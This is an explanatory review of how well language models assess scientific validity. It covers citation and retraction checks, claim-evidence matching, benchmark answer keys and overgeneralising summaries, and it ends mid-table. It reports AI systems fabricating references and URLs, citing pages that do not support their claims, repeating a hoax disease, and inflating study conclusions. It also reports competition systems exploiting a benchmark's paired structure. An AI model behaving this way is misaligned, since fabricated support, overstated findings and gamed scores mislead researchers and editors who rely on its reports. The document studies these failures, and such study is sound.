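# How Far Language Models Can Assess Scientific Validity, and What Human Oversight They Require

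## What does judging scientific validity involve, and how is a judge tested?

Scientific publishing depends on readers who decide whether a study's conclusion follows from what its authors did. Referees do this for journals and conferences, panels for funders, and medical reviewers when they pool trials to find out which treatment works. Large language models, programs that learn to read and write from vast amounts of text, now do parts of this work. They check references, look for mistakes, grade studies and write whole reviews. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the artificial intelligence conference AAAI used one to review all 22,977 papers in the main track of its 2026 meeting.

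Published scores for these systems range from almost zero to almost perfect. Much of that spread comes from differences in the task, the tools the model had, and the answer key the testers used.

### Validity and its neighbours

*Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of Shadish, Cook and Campbell's (2002) textbook on experiments, defines "validity" as the approximate truth of an inference. Validity is therefore a property of inferences, not methods, and a randomized experiment can still lead to a false conclusion if too many people drop out of one group or the sample is too small to show the effect. The chapter's opening example is Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. The inference that Hans could do arithmetic was wrong because he was reacting to cues from the people around him.

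They split the judgment into four questions. Do the treatment and the outcome really vary together (statistical conclusion validity)? Does one cause the other (internal validity)? Do the people, treatments and measures in the study represent the general concepts the authors name (construct validity)? Would the relation hold for other people, settings and measures (external validity)? In medicine, *How to Assess the External Validity and Model Validity of Therapeutic Trials* similarly defines validity as the degree to which a result is likely to be true and free from bias. Under both definitions, someone reading a single paper has to judge whether the study's methods and evidence justify its conclusion.

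In an invented study, a hospital offers an evening walking group to 1,000 patients recovering from a heart attack, and 400 of them join. Two years later, 5% of the joiners and 10% of the others have had a second attack, and the researchers conclude that the group halves the risk. Three referees might all like this conclusion, because it is important, plausible (exercise is good for the heart) and, if nobody has studied such groups before, new. But it is invalid, because the patients who felt too ill to walk stayed at home, and the joiners would probably have had fewer attacks even without the group. The comparison therefore cannot show that walking prevents heart attacks, though it may well do so.

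A judge who approves a paper because its conclusion sounds right has judged plausibility rather than validity. Language models can make this mistake, at least in formal logic. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) asked models whether a conclusion followed from two premises. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, but its conclusion is false. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines" has a true conclusion that does not follow. When validity and plausibility agreed, the open model Qwen2.5-32B was right at least 98% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 61% on valid arguments with false conclusions and to 68% on invalid arguments with true ones. Asking it to reason step by step raised those figures to 93% and 87%. Syllogisms are much simpler than studies, and these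 models are small by late-2026 standards, so the results are a reason to test for this mistake but don't show how often current systems make it.

In their written guidance, journals separate validity from novelty and importance. Springer's *Peer reviewer guidance* for its Discover journals lists validity under one heading and originality and significance under another. For registered reports, where referees approve the plan before anyone collects data, the importance of the question counts at the planning stage, but editors do not weigh importance, novelty or conclusiveness after the results are reported.

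Agreement among referees does not show that they are right. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine two committees that would agree with each other but be wrong, because both pick papers by the number of references.

### The tasks, and the systems that attempt them

Assessing validity involves at least five tasks. For the walking study, a reviewer would first check whether the rehabilitation trial it cites exists, whether the trial's findings are described accurately, and whether the journal has retracted it. The second task is to compare claims with evidence, by checking whether the abstract claims more than the results table supports. The third is to look for errors, such as the self-selection of the walkers or a mistake in the percentages. The fourth is to rate study quality, usually by filling in a structured form on risk of bias, which is how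 far the design and conduct could have distorted the result. The fifth is to recommend accepting, revising or rejecting the paper, which also involves judging its novelty and importance. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) left novelty and importance out of its test because they lack a clear ground truth.

A system can be good at one job and poor at another. On the astrophysics papers in that test, one system caught 91% of the numerical errors but only 27% of the misrepresented citations.

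Systems also differ in what they can check. A bare model receives the paper as text and returns text, so its information about the cited literature comes from training. A model with web search can open a cited paper and find a retraction issued after the model's training ended. An agent, which runs a model in a loop with access to files and a programming language, can recompute a table instead of estimating whether it looks right.

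An agent may not use the tools it has. Zubeldia and colleagues ran the coding agent Claude Code with two sets of instructions. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, it read the paper and replied without writing any code. Given long, detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts across the astrophysics papers but never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have. Their own system, Skepthical, requires that download, and it found far more of the citation errors in astrophysics. The requirement brought no clear gain in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature.

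Evidence from physics also suggests that leading models can draw on much of the literature without searching for it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents, with and without web search, on 50 unpublished research calculations, each typically a day's work or less for a world expert. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with search and 46 without; Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Each agent had a single run, so gaps of this size could be due to chance.

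All such results reflect the time of testing. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a failure measured on one model is evidence about that model at that time, while a measured ability tends to last because later models build on it.

### Where the right answers come from

To score a judge, testers need an answer key, an independent record of the right answers. No key records validity directly, so each uses a proxy, and different proxies misrepresent validity in different ways.

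One way to test a reviewer is to plant known errors in real papers and count how many the reviewer finds. Zubeldia and colleagues spread twelve errors, from subtle to blatant, over three copies of most papers and left a fourth copy unaltered to check for false alarms. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak also deleted text, such as the sentence explaining how a psychology paper's main measure was calculated. The tester knows what each planted error is and where it is. But planted errors may not resemble the ones scientists make, and nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. The original papers also have flaws, so a complaint that matches no planted error may still be correct. Litvak acknowledges these limits. Both tests also relied on language models to decide whether a review had caught an error, with only light human checking.

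**Errata and retractions.** Some tests use real errors made by scientists. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) uses 26 mathematics and computer science papers, with 29 errors between them, from SPOT, a collection of papers whose verified mistakes led to corrections or retractions. The original SPOT grader required an exact keyword match with the recorded error, while Google's accepts any logically equivalent description, so a review that describes the error in different words could fail the original grader but pass Google's.

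A retraction is also a poor label for invalidity in general. Among 12,651 papers matched to retraction records in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), only 27% have notices that cite errors or unreliable results. Notices cite fake-paper businesses or manipulated peer review for 22%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. Many notices give several reasons. A plagiarised study can still be valid, and a paper with no notice may be sound or may never have been checked.

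**Expert ratings.** Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms taken from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists rated separately whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it. This method comes closest to measuring what an editor wants to know. It is limited by disagreement among the scientists, who differed on correctness for about one in seven of the criticisms that two of them rated.

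**Replications** by other researchers can supply the answer key. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) uses 402 replication outcomes from the social and behavioural sciences for training and 30 for testing, which were unpublished at the time so that the answers could not be looked up. A replication may fail because the effect does not extend to other people or settings, even if the original inference about its own participants was valid. An invalid study can also replicate, as the walking study would in any hospital where the sickest patients stay at home. A narrower key records only whether the original data and code reproduce the published numbers, which they can do even when the analysis is invalid. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) converts official reports of such reproduction attempts into a four-level score.

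In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, which provides the most reliable answer key for testing a judge. A person must still confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, and Gusev and Bernal Neira count this comparison as part of reviewing a machine-checked result. Physics seldom has such a strong check. *PHYRD* (2026) notes that a calculation can give the right number without establishing that the argument behind it is valid.

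Answer keys also contain mistakes. Chandra and colleagues reported one failure by GPT-6 Astra, but they had initially marked several more of its answers wrong. They went back to the physicists who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in each of those additional cases.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same thing on a larger scale when physicists audited six well-known tests. In the three sets drawn from public exercises, 148 of the 152 audited "errors" came from faulty questions, reference answers or grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. On the physics part of the test Humanity's Last Exam, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to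 78.7%, but the higher score covers only the 116 questions retained from the original 202. For four of the six tests, the auditors examined only questions the model had failed every time, so they could find right answers marked wrong but not wrong answers that a faulty key had marked right.

A disagreement between a strong model and the answer key is therefore a reason to recheck both. This takes expert time, which few test designers set aside.

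### Four numbers, and what a low error rate does to them

*Sensitivity*, which many papers call recall, is the share of real errors that a checker finds. *Specificity* is the share of sound items that it leaves unflagged. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. Precision affects editors most directly, and it depends on how common errors are as well as on the checker itself.

Suppose 50 papers in 1,000 have a serious error, and a checker has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

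| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms are correct, a precision of 32%. The same checker would have a precision of 90% on a test set in which half the papers are faulty. With 5% of papers faulty, as before, it would need a specificity of 99% to reach a precision of about 83%. A score from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how many false accusations a journal would have to sort through.

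In the peer reviews of language technology papers that *PremiseCheck* (2026) examines, only 4.8% of comments contain a factual error. Comments flagged by its checker are two to three times as likely to contain an error as comments picked at random, so roughly one flag in seven to ten is right. The flags can help a person decide where to look first, but they are not reliable enough to act on without reading the comment.

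Many tests report only part of this. Litvak measured only sensitivity. One model found 66 of 100 planted errors while making 704 comments on ten papers, but it is not known how many of the other comments were sound. The same term can also mean different things. In Zubeldia and colleagues, the "false-positive rate" is the share of flags on clean papers that are clearly false, whereas in medical statistics it is the share of healthy cases that a test flags.

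When the key is another person's opinion, researchers often use *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects agreement for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can be low even when raw agreement is high if nearly all items fall in one category. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study agreed on the correctness of 85.8% of criticisms, but because they rated most criticisms correct, chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement, and kappa was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer a different correction for chance, Gwet's AC1, which gives 0.82 for the same ratings. Raw agreement and kappa are best reported together. Neither measures calibration, which is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

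### How consistent are people?

The best-known measurement of human reviewing comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) compared the two rounds in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
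| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Committees split | 43 | 203 |
| Both rejected or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Cohen's kappa, from these counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |

About half of the list of accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. If the 2021 committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, about 77% of the list would have changed, so reviewing was informative. It was less informative for the top papers. If the conference had accepted only the papers that one committee chose for talks or special mention, the other committee would have left out 89% of them.

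These were decisions about acceptance, and validity was only one criterion. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, estimate that half of the variation in scores, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. They cite novelty as a subjective criterion and rigour as a more objective one. In 2021 the organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. In two more cases, both committees saw a flaw but disagreed about whether it was fatal. Most of the 203 splits presumably had less clear-cut causes.

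The newest figures come from a simulation in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026), which fitted a model to the first-round ratings of 40,458 papers at another machine learning conference, ICLR 2027. When new simulated reviewers judged the same submissions, they chose 47% of the papers on the original accepted list, compared with 32% expected by chance. When the simulated scores converged as real scores had during discussion in 2024 and 2025, but without any new information about the papers, reviewers agreed more and the accepted list got worse. The simulation measures quality by what reviewers' judgments have in common, so it would not detect an error that every reviewer missed.

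An AI judge that matched a NeurIPS committee's accept-or-reject decisions 77% of the time would do as well as a second human committee. But that agreement would not show whether the judge had noticed that the walkers were self-selected, so Kim and colleagues had their experts rate individual criticisms instead of verdicts.

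## Can a model check whether a source exists, says what is claimed and still stands?

Checking a reference involves four separate questions: whether the cited source exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, whether its publisher has withdrawn it, and whether it is credible.

A source can exist without supporting the claim it is cited for, and it can later be withdrawn. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) is a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. Its discussion section describes "bixonimania" as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light. The reference it gives is to a real document on a preprint server, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, so a search for the title would have found it. But according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists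 Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, a Swedish researcher and her team had made up the disease and posted two fake papers about it. At least one of them stated that the whole paper was invented, so it could not support a claim about real patients. The server has since taken both down.

### Does the source exist?

When a language model writes a reference from memory, it combines likely names, words and numbers, and the result may not match any publication. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, examines one such reference. The reference names three psychologists who have published together, and its title uses words from the titles of their real papers. The volume number fits the year. The DOI, a permanent identifier for an article, begins like others from the same journal but does not link to anything.

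Giving the model web search does not remove the problem. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems offered as citations. When an address failed to open, they classed it as stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had a copy, and as fabricated if it did not. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of addresses were classed as fabricated, and 5% to 18% failed to open overall. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "fabricated" pages may have been real.

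Deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report, together fabricated 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. The gap comes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses and fabricated 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5%, less than most of the ordinary search models. All ten systems date from 2025 or earlier.

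Simple software can remove most dead links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tries each address and looks it up in the archive, and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of addresses that failed to open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, a separate breakdown of the final answers still lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as probably fabricated. Paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors left between 10% and 20% of addresses undecided. The smaller GPT-5 nano also ran the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

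Fabricated references have also got past authors, editors and referees into journals. In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who ran an automated checker over nearly 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers (Columbia Nursing, *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, 2026). The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading.

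The true number is probably higher. The audit could check only references with an identifier from PubMed, the US index of medical literature, and an invented article is less likely than a real one to have such an identifier. This requirement excluded 23% of the 125.6 million references, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026).

False alarms could inflate the count. About one in 24,000 of the checked references was fabricated. A checker that wrongly flagged 0.1% of genuine references would produce 97,000 false alarms, or 24 for every fabrication in the audit. Topaz's group used AI to tell fabrications from harmless differences such as shortened titles, so the count depends heavily on how well that step worked. They validated the method on 500 records. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic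 reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods.

*Nature* checked a similar tool by hand. The company Grounded AI ran its software over more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and the journalists examined the 100 it ranked most suspicious. In 65 they confirmed at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. In 22 the suspicious references were genuine, and the other 13 were unclear. The tool's precision was between 65% and 78% for these 100 publications, and would probably be lower further down the list. Some false alarms arose because journals format references differently. Naddaf and Quill estimate that more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million publications from 2025 contain an invalid reference, if the rate of 65 in 4,000 holds generally.

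Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the *Lancet* audit "simplistic" because it did not separate references that matter to a paper's conclusions from those that do not. A fabricated trial adds false data to a review that pools published trials, but a fabricated reference in an introductory remark about how common a disease is may leave the result untouched. One paper in the audit had 18 fabricated references out of 30, but 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. Topaz thinks a correction, rather than a retraction, may be enough when the fabricated references are incidental. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, would retract every affected paper, because authors are responsible for all of the text. When the audit ended, publishers had acted on fewer than 2% of the affected papers.

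Hosseini's distinction is the important one for validity because a fabricated reference is good evidence that an author did not check the text, but does not by itself show that the conclusion has lost its support. That depends on the reference's role in the argument, which none of the existence checks described here measures.

### Does it support the sentence that cites it?

Hosseini considers references to real work that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete a bigger problem than invented ones. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how often models produce citations that do not back up their claims. They had 14 models with web search write cited reports. Software matched each sentence to its citation and tried to open the link. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These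 are some of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

All eleven commercial models cited working links at least 94% of the time and relevant pages at least 80% of the time, but the cited pages supported the models' claims only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. Someone who clicks on a few citations to see whether they look right will usually reach a working page on the right subject, and may trust the report more than it deserves.

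Models' citations supported their claims less often when the models were allowed to search more. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of searches and page visits from 2 to 150. GPT-5.4's factual accuracy fell from 79% to 17%, and more than half of that drop came between limits of 2 and 10. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The average drop was 42 percentage points, but the rates of working links and relevant sources stayed above 92% throughout.

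One likely cause is that facts get separated from their sources when a system combines many documents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source deep research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another, and compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. Agents that condensed or quoted a single document made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, one of the three systems, the agent that summarised all the documents from a search together made mistakes in 62%. These mistakes include missing or incomplete citations as well as false statements. The result supports using checkers that compare one claim with one opened document, and it may explain why a model can be unreliable when writing a report but still useful for checking one.

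The scores in the table also depend on how strict the test was. A citation failed if the page contradicted the sentence or did not mention the fact, or if the judge was unsure. When a link came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, which may include some that the link was not meant to support. The judge was a language model, which the researchers had calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts.

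Several of the same researchers then tested such judges directly in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). They built a long report on 25 topics, from calculus to beekeeping, and altered about 60% of its cited claims. One altered claim, with a calculus textbook as its source, was that a Taylor series is a *finite* sum of terms. The textbook is relevant but defines the series as an infinite sum, so a good checker should accept the source as relevant and reject the claim. Eight models judged 624 pairs of claim and source. Six models, including two of those eight, had drafted the answer key, and a person had reviewed it.

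The judges rejected about 86% of claims with the subtlest alterations, such as a fact credited to the wrong person, and nearly all claims that stated the opposite of the truth. But they also rejected many claims that the source supported, from 18% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for GPT-OSS-120B. As detectors of unsupported citations, they therefore have high sensitivity but a specificity of only 53% to 82%.

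The judge's errors could explain some of the gap between 77% and a perfect score, since a judge that wrongly rejects 30% of supported claims would give a flawless report 70%. However, the altered report was deliberately difficult, so the error rates measured on it may not apply to ordinary reports. Strict judging alone is a less convincing explanation for GPT-5.4's fall to 17%.

An editor would face many false alarms too. Suppose a paper has 100 citations, 10 of them unsupported, and the checker has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. It flags 9 of the bad citations and 27 of the good ones, so only one flag in four is right. Checking the 36 flagged citations is still much less work than checking all 100, and it misses only one bad citation. But because most of the flags are wrong, rejecting a paper for its number of flags would be a mistake.

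The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the differences between the eight judges on factual support were within the margin of error. When the six models that drafted the answer key disagreed about factual support, each matched the person's final ruling only 43% to 67% of the time, so it makes sense to have people check such cases.

A checker can also make its verdict easier to review. Hirsch and colleagues built one that must first copy out the passages that support a sentence, and software confirms that those words appear in the source. A person who doubts a verdict can start from the quoted passages instead of searching the whole document. The checker's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

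These tests used web pages and general topics. Scientific citations are often harder to check because the supporting evidence may be in a table or behind a paywall.

### Has the journal retracted it?

A retraction comes after publication, so old copies of a paper often don't mention it. A model without web access therefore has to rely on what it learned in training to identify retracted papers.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested what three offline models remember by giving them the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles. The test favoured the models because all the articles had attracted wide attention online and journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B still identified only 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%.

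All three models correctly identified the same 14 articles, where chance would predict fewer than one, so they had retained some information. But the details they gave were usually wrong. Gemma 3 correctly identified a famous paper on near-ambient superconductivity as retracted by *Nature*, but gave data fabrication as a reason. According to the official notice, the paper misreported where its materials came from and how its authors made and processed their measurements. When the models answered "no", they often cited the lack of any mention of a retraction in the title or abstract, which suggests that their answers depended on a label in the text instead of retained information about the paper's history.

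Thelwall also ran the models on 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals published by MDPI. Given the full text, they made 55 false claims of retraction, some with an invented notice attached. Nearly half of the runs gave no usable answer, and the error rate among the remaining 49,000 or so was 0.11%. This specificity is excellent, but a program that always answered "no" would score 100%. The low rate also does not mean that the models judged the articles to be sound. When Thelwall asked whether the articles contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma 3 answered yes for at least 97% of them in every journal.

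A checker that looks the article up can match the reference against records instead of relying on a model's memory. It needs the right DOI and a current list of retractions, and much of the work needs no language model. For example, the French research agency CNRS offers its scientists a tool, bibCheck, that reports whether a reference matches an existing or a retracted work, according to Naddaf and Quill. A model could still help when a reference is garbled or has no DOI, or when someone needs to know why the journal retracted the paper.

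Thelwall notes that the web versions of chatbots can search for retractions, but did not test them. There still seems to be no published score for models with search on this task. Such a score would have to show how often a model searches without being told to and how often it then gets the answer right. GPT-5 nano's tendency to repeat flagged addresses suggests also measuring whether a model changes its answer after it finds a notice.

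Even a perfect lookup would establish only a paper's official status, so the bixonimania papers would have passed for as long as they stayed online.

### Does it deserve belief?

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented the disease bixonimania to show her students how information gets into language models. In early 2024 she and her team published two blog posts about it and then the two fake papers. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she filled the papers with warnings. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the university and its city do not exist, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise.

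Chatbots repeated the claims anyway. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said too much blue light caused it, according to Smithsonian magazine. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids. In Osmanovic Thunström's own trials, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

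She attributes the answers mainly to training data collected from the web. Live search seems at least as likely a source for the April 2024 answers, because they appeared within weeks of the posts and training a new model usually takes longer. If so, search helps with one of the checks and hinders another. It lets a model find recent retraction notices but also recent hoaxes, and when only four documents exist on a subject, there are no others to contradict them.

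Then the dermatology article cited the disease as real. Osmanovic Thunström says that chatbots then treated the disease as better established because a peer-reviewed journal had mentioned it. In March 2026 the journal, *Cureus*, withdrew the article. Its notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), identifies three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and says that the editorial staff no longer trust the accuracy or provenance of the work. The authors disagree with the decision. Their objection has some force under Hosseini's distinction, because the measurements on the 250 patients did not depend on the passing remark about bixonimania. The editors, however, treated the reference as evidence about how the authors had put the article together.

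Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after *Nature* reported on the hoax in April 2026, but this is weak evidence that their judgment improved. The disease now has its own Wikipedia page, so a model can get the right answer by repeating reports of the hoax, just as it once repeated the fake papers. The original episode is also limited evidence, because it consists of a handful of answers from 2024 models and there is no count of how many questions did not lead a model to mention the disease.

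A proper test would mix unfamiliar fake papers with genuine ones, none of them discussed online, and count how many of each the model rejected. The bixonimania papers would be among the easiest to identify as fake, because anyone who read them closely could see the jokes. A careful forger would leave out the jokes, so the model would have to judge the study by its methods and data.

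## Can a model tell whether a claim is supported by evidence and will hold up?

Suppose a trial with 40 patients finds that a supplement lowers blood pressure by six points, and the paper reports the same figure in its text and its results table. Comparing the two shows that the evidence supports the claim. But the claim may still be false. If the difference was a fluke, a repeat with 4,000 patients would find no effect. Researchers test whether models can tell if a claim is true by having them forecast the results of experiments and replications.

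Claims that are supported by the evidence in their own papers often fail to hold up. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises SCORE, a programme in which hundreds of researchers repeated studies from the social and behavioural sciences. Of 164 papers with positive results, 49% replicated by the usual standard, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. Small samples in the replications do not explain the failures, because the replications had a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). Most of the original claims presumably matched their papers' tables, so a model that perfectly checked each claim against those tables would still have approved many findings that failed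 to replicate.

### Matching a claim to its evidence

To verify a claim, a model has to find it in the paper, find the passages, tables or figures that bear on it, and label the claim as supported, refuted or undecided. Most tests cover only part of this process.

*Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents CLAIM-BENCH, an early test of the first two steps. Four doctoral students marked claims in 100 AI papers from 2024 and linked each claim to the passages that support it, which gave just over 300 pairs. Six models then did the same task on the full papers. They were scored with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is high only when both are high. The best F1 was 0.59 for claims (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 0.47 for evidence (GPT-4 Turbo). GPT-4 Turbo found 69% of the evidence the students had marked, but the students had marked only 34% of the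 passages it offered.

People did not fully agree on this task either. When other annotators re-annotated 30 of the papers, F1 between pairs of annotators averaged 0.76 for claims and 0.66 for evidence. The models still fell well short of these figures, which are a fairer ceiling than 1. When a model searched separately for the evidence behind each claim, it found more evidence but also returned more noise. Claude returned 639 claim-evidence pairs this way, about twice as many as the students had marked.

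Newer models seem much better at finding claims. *Large Language Models for Reviewing Research Papers* (Simeonova, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, tested Gemini 3 Flash on papers from the NeurIPS conference. The model found 99% of the main claims with a precision of 75%, and many of its errors came from splitting one claim into several. These scores are not directly comparable with those from CLAIM-BENCH because the thesis used a different answer key, which covered only main claims.

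*SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and more careful test of the third step, labelling. Earlier testers usually made refuted claims by rewriting true ones, often just by inserting "not", and a model can learn to spot such edits without looking at the evidence. *SciClaimEval* takes sentences from 180 published papers in machine learning, language technology and medicine and leaves their wording unchanged. Annotators instead edited the table or figure behind each sentence so that it no longer supported the claim, for instance by swapping two labels in a chart's legend. Each sentence is therefore paired with both supporting and non-supporting evidence, so a model cannot work out the correct label from the wording alone.

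This design allows a stricter score, *pair accuracy*. A model gets credit for a claim only if it accepts the claim with the original evidence and rejects it with the altered evidence. A program that always answers "supported" gets about half of the single items right but no pairs, and random guessing gets 25% of pairs right.

Fourteen research teams competed on this dataset in 2026. The best two systems reached a pair accuracy of 98.1%, but this figure is misleading because all six top-ranked systems exploited the pairing, typically by comparing the two versions of a table and giving them opposite labels (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task*). A referee never has a second, altered copy of the table to compare with. The best system that judged each item on its own scored 73.8%.

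Leading commercial models did about as well without the pairs. On the development set, one team measured 74.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 70.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another team reported 82.7% for a longer procedure that splits a claim into parts and checks them repeatedly, though people had reviewed some of the cases in its official runs.

Ho and colleagues conclude that checking a single claim remains an open problem, but the best independent system scored nearly as well as people. On a sample of 80 items, human annotators had an average F1 of 87.9 out of 100 for tables and 89.6 for figures. The system scored 86.5 on the whole test set. Pair accuracy is lower because one mistake makes the whole pair wrong. If errors were scattered at random, a judge who is right 86.5% of the time would get about 75% of pairs right, and the human annotators would get just under 80%. The annotators were graduate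 students and AI researchers, so specialists might do better, especially on the medical papers.

The dataset is also easier than real reviewing in some ways. It has no "undecided" label, and the annotators set aside claims with terms such as "large margin", which the evidence cannot settle. Each item comes with the relevant table or figure, so the model does not have to look for it. About half of the items are mismatched, but nobody knows how common such mismatches are in published papers. If they are rare, most of the flags from a checker this accurate would be false.

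### When a summary claims more than the study

Many people read only a summary of a study, and the summary may claim more than the evidence supports. One trial found that weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The open model LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the doses, the time limit and the placebo, and added a claim about safety that was not in the trial's stated conclusion.

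Overgeneralisation means turning a result about one sample into a general rule. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) looked for it in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The paper counted a conclusion as generalised if it made a claim about a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense, or recommended an action. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion, and how many of their summaries by several of the newer models did.

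| | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

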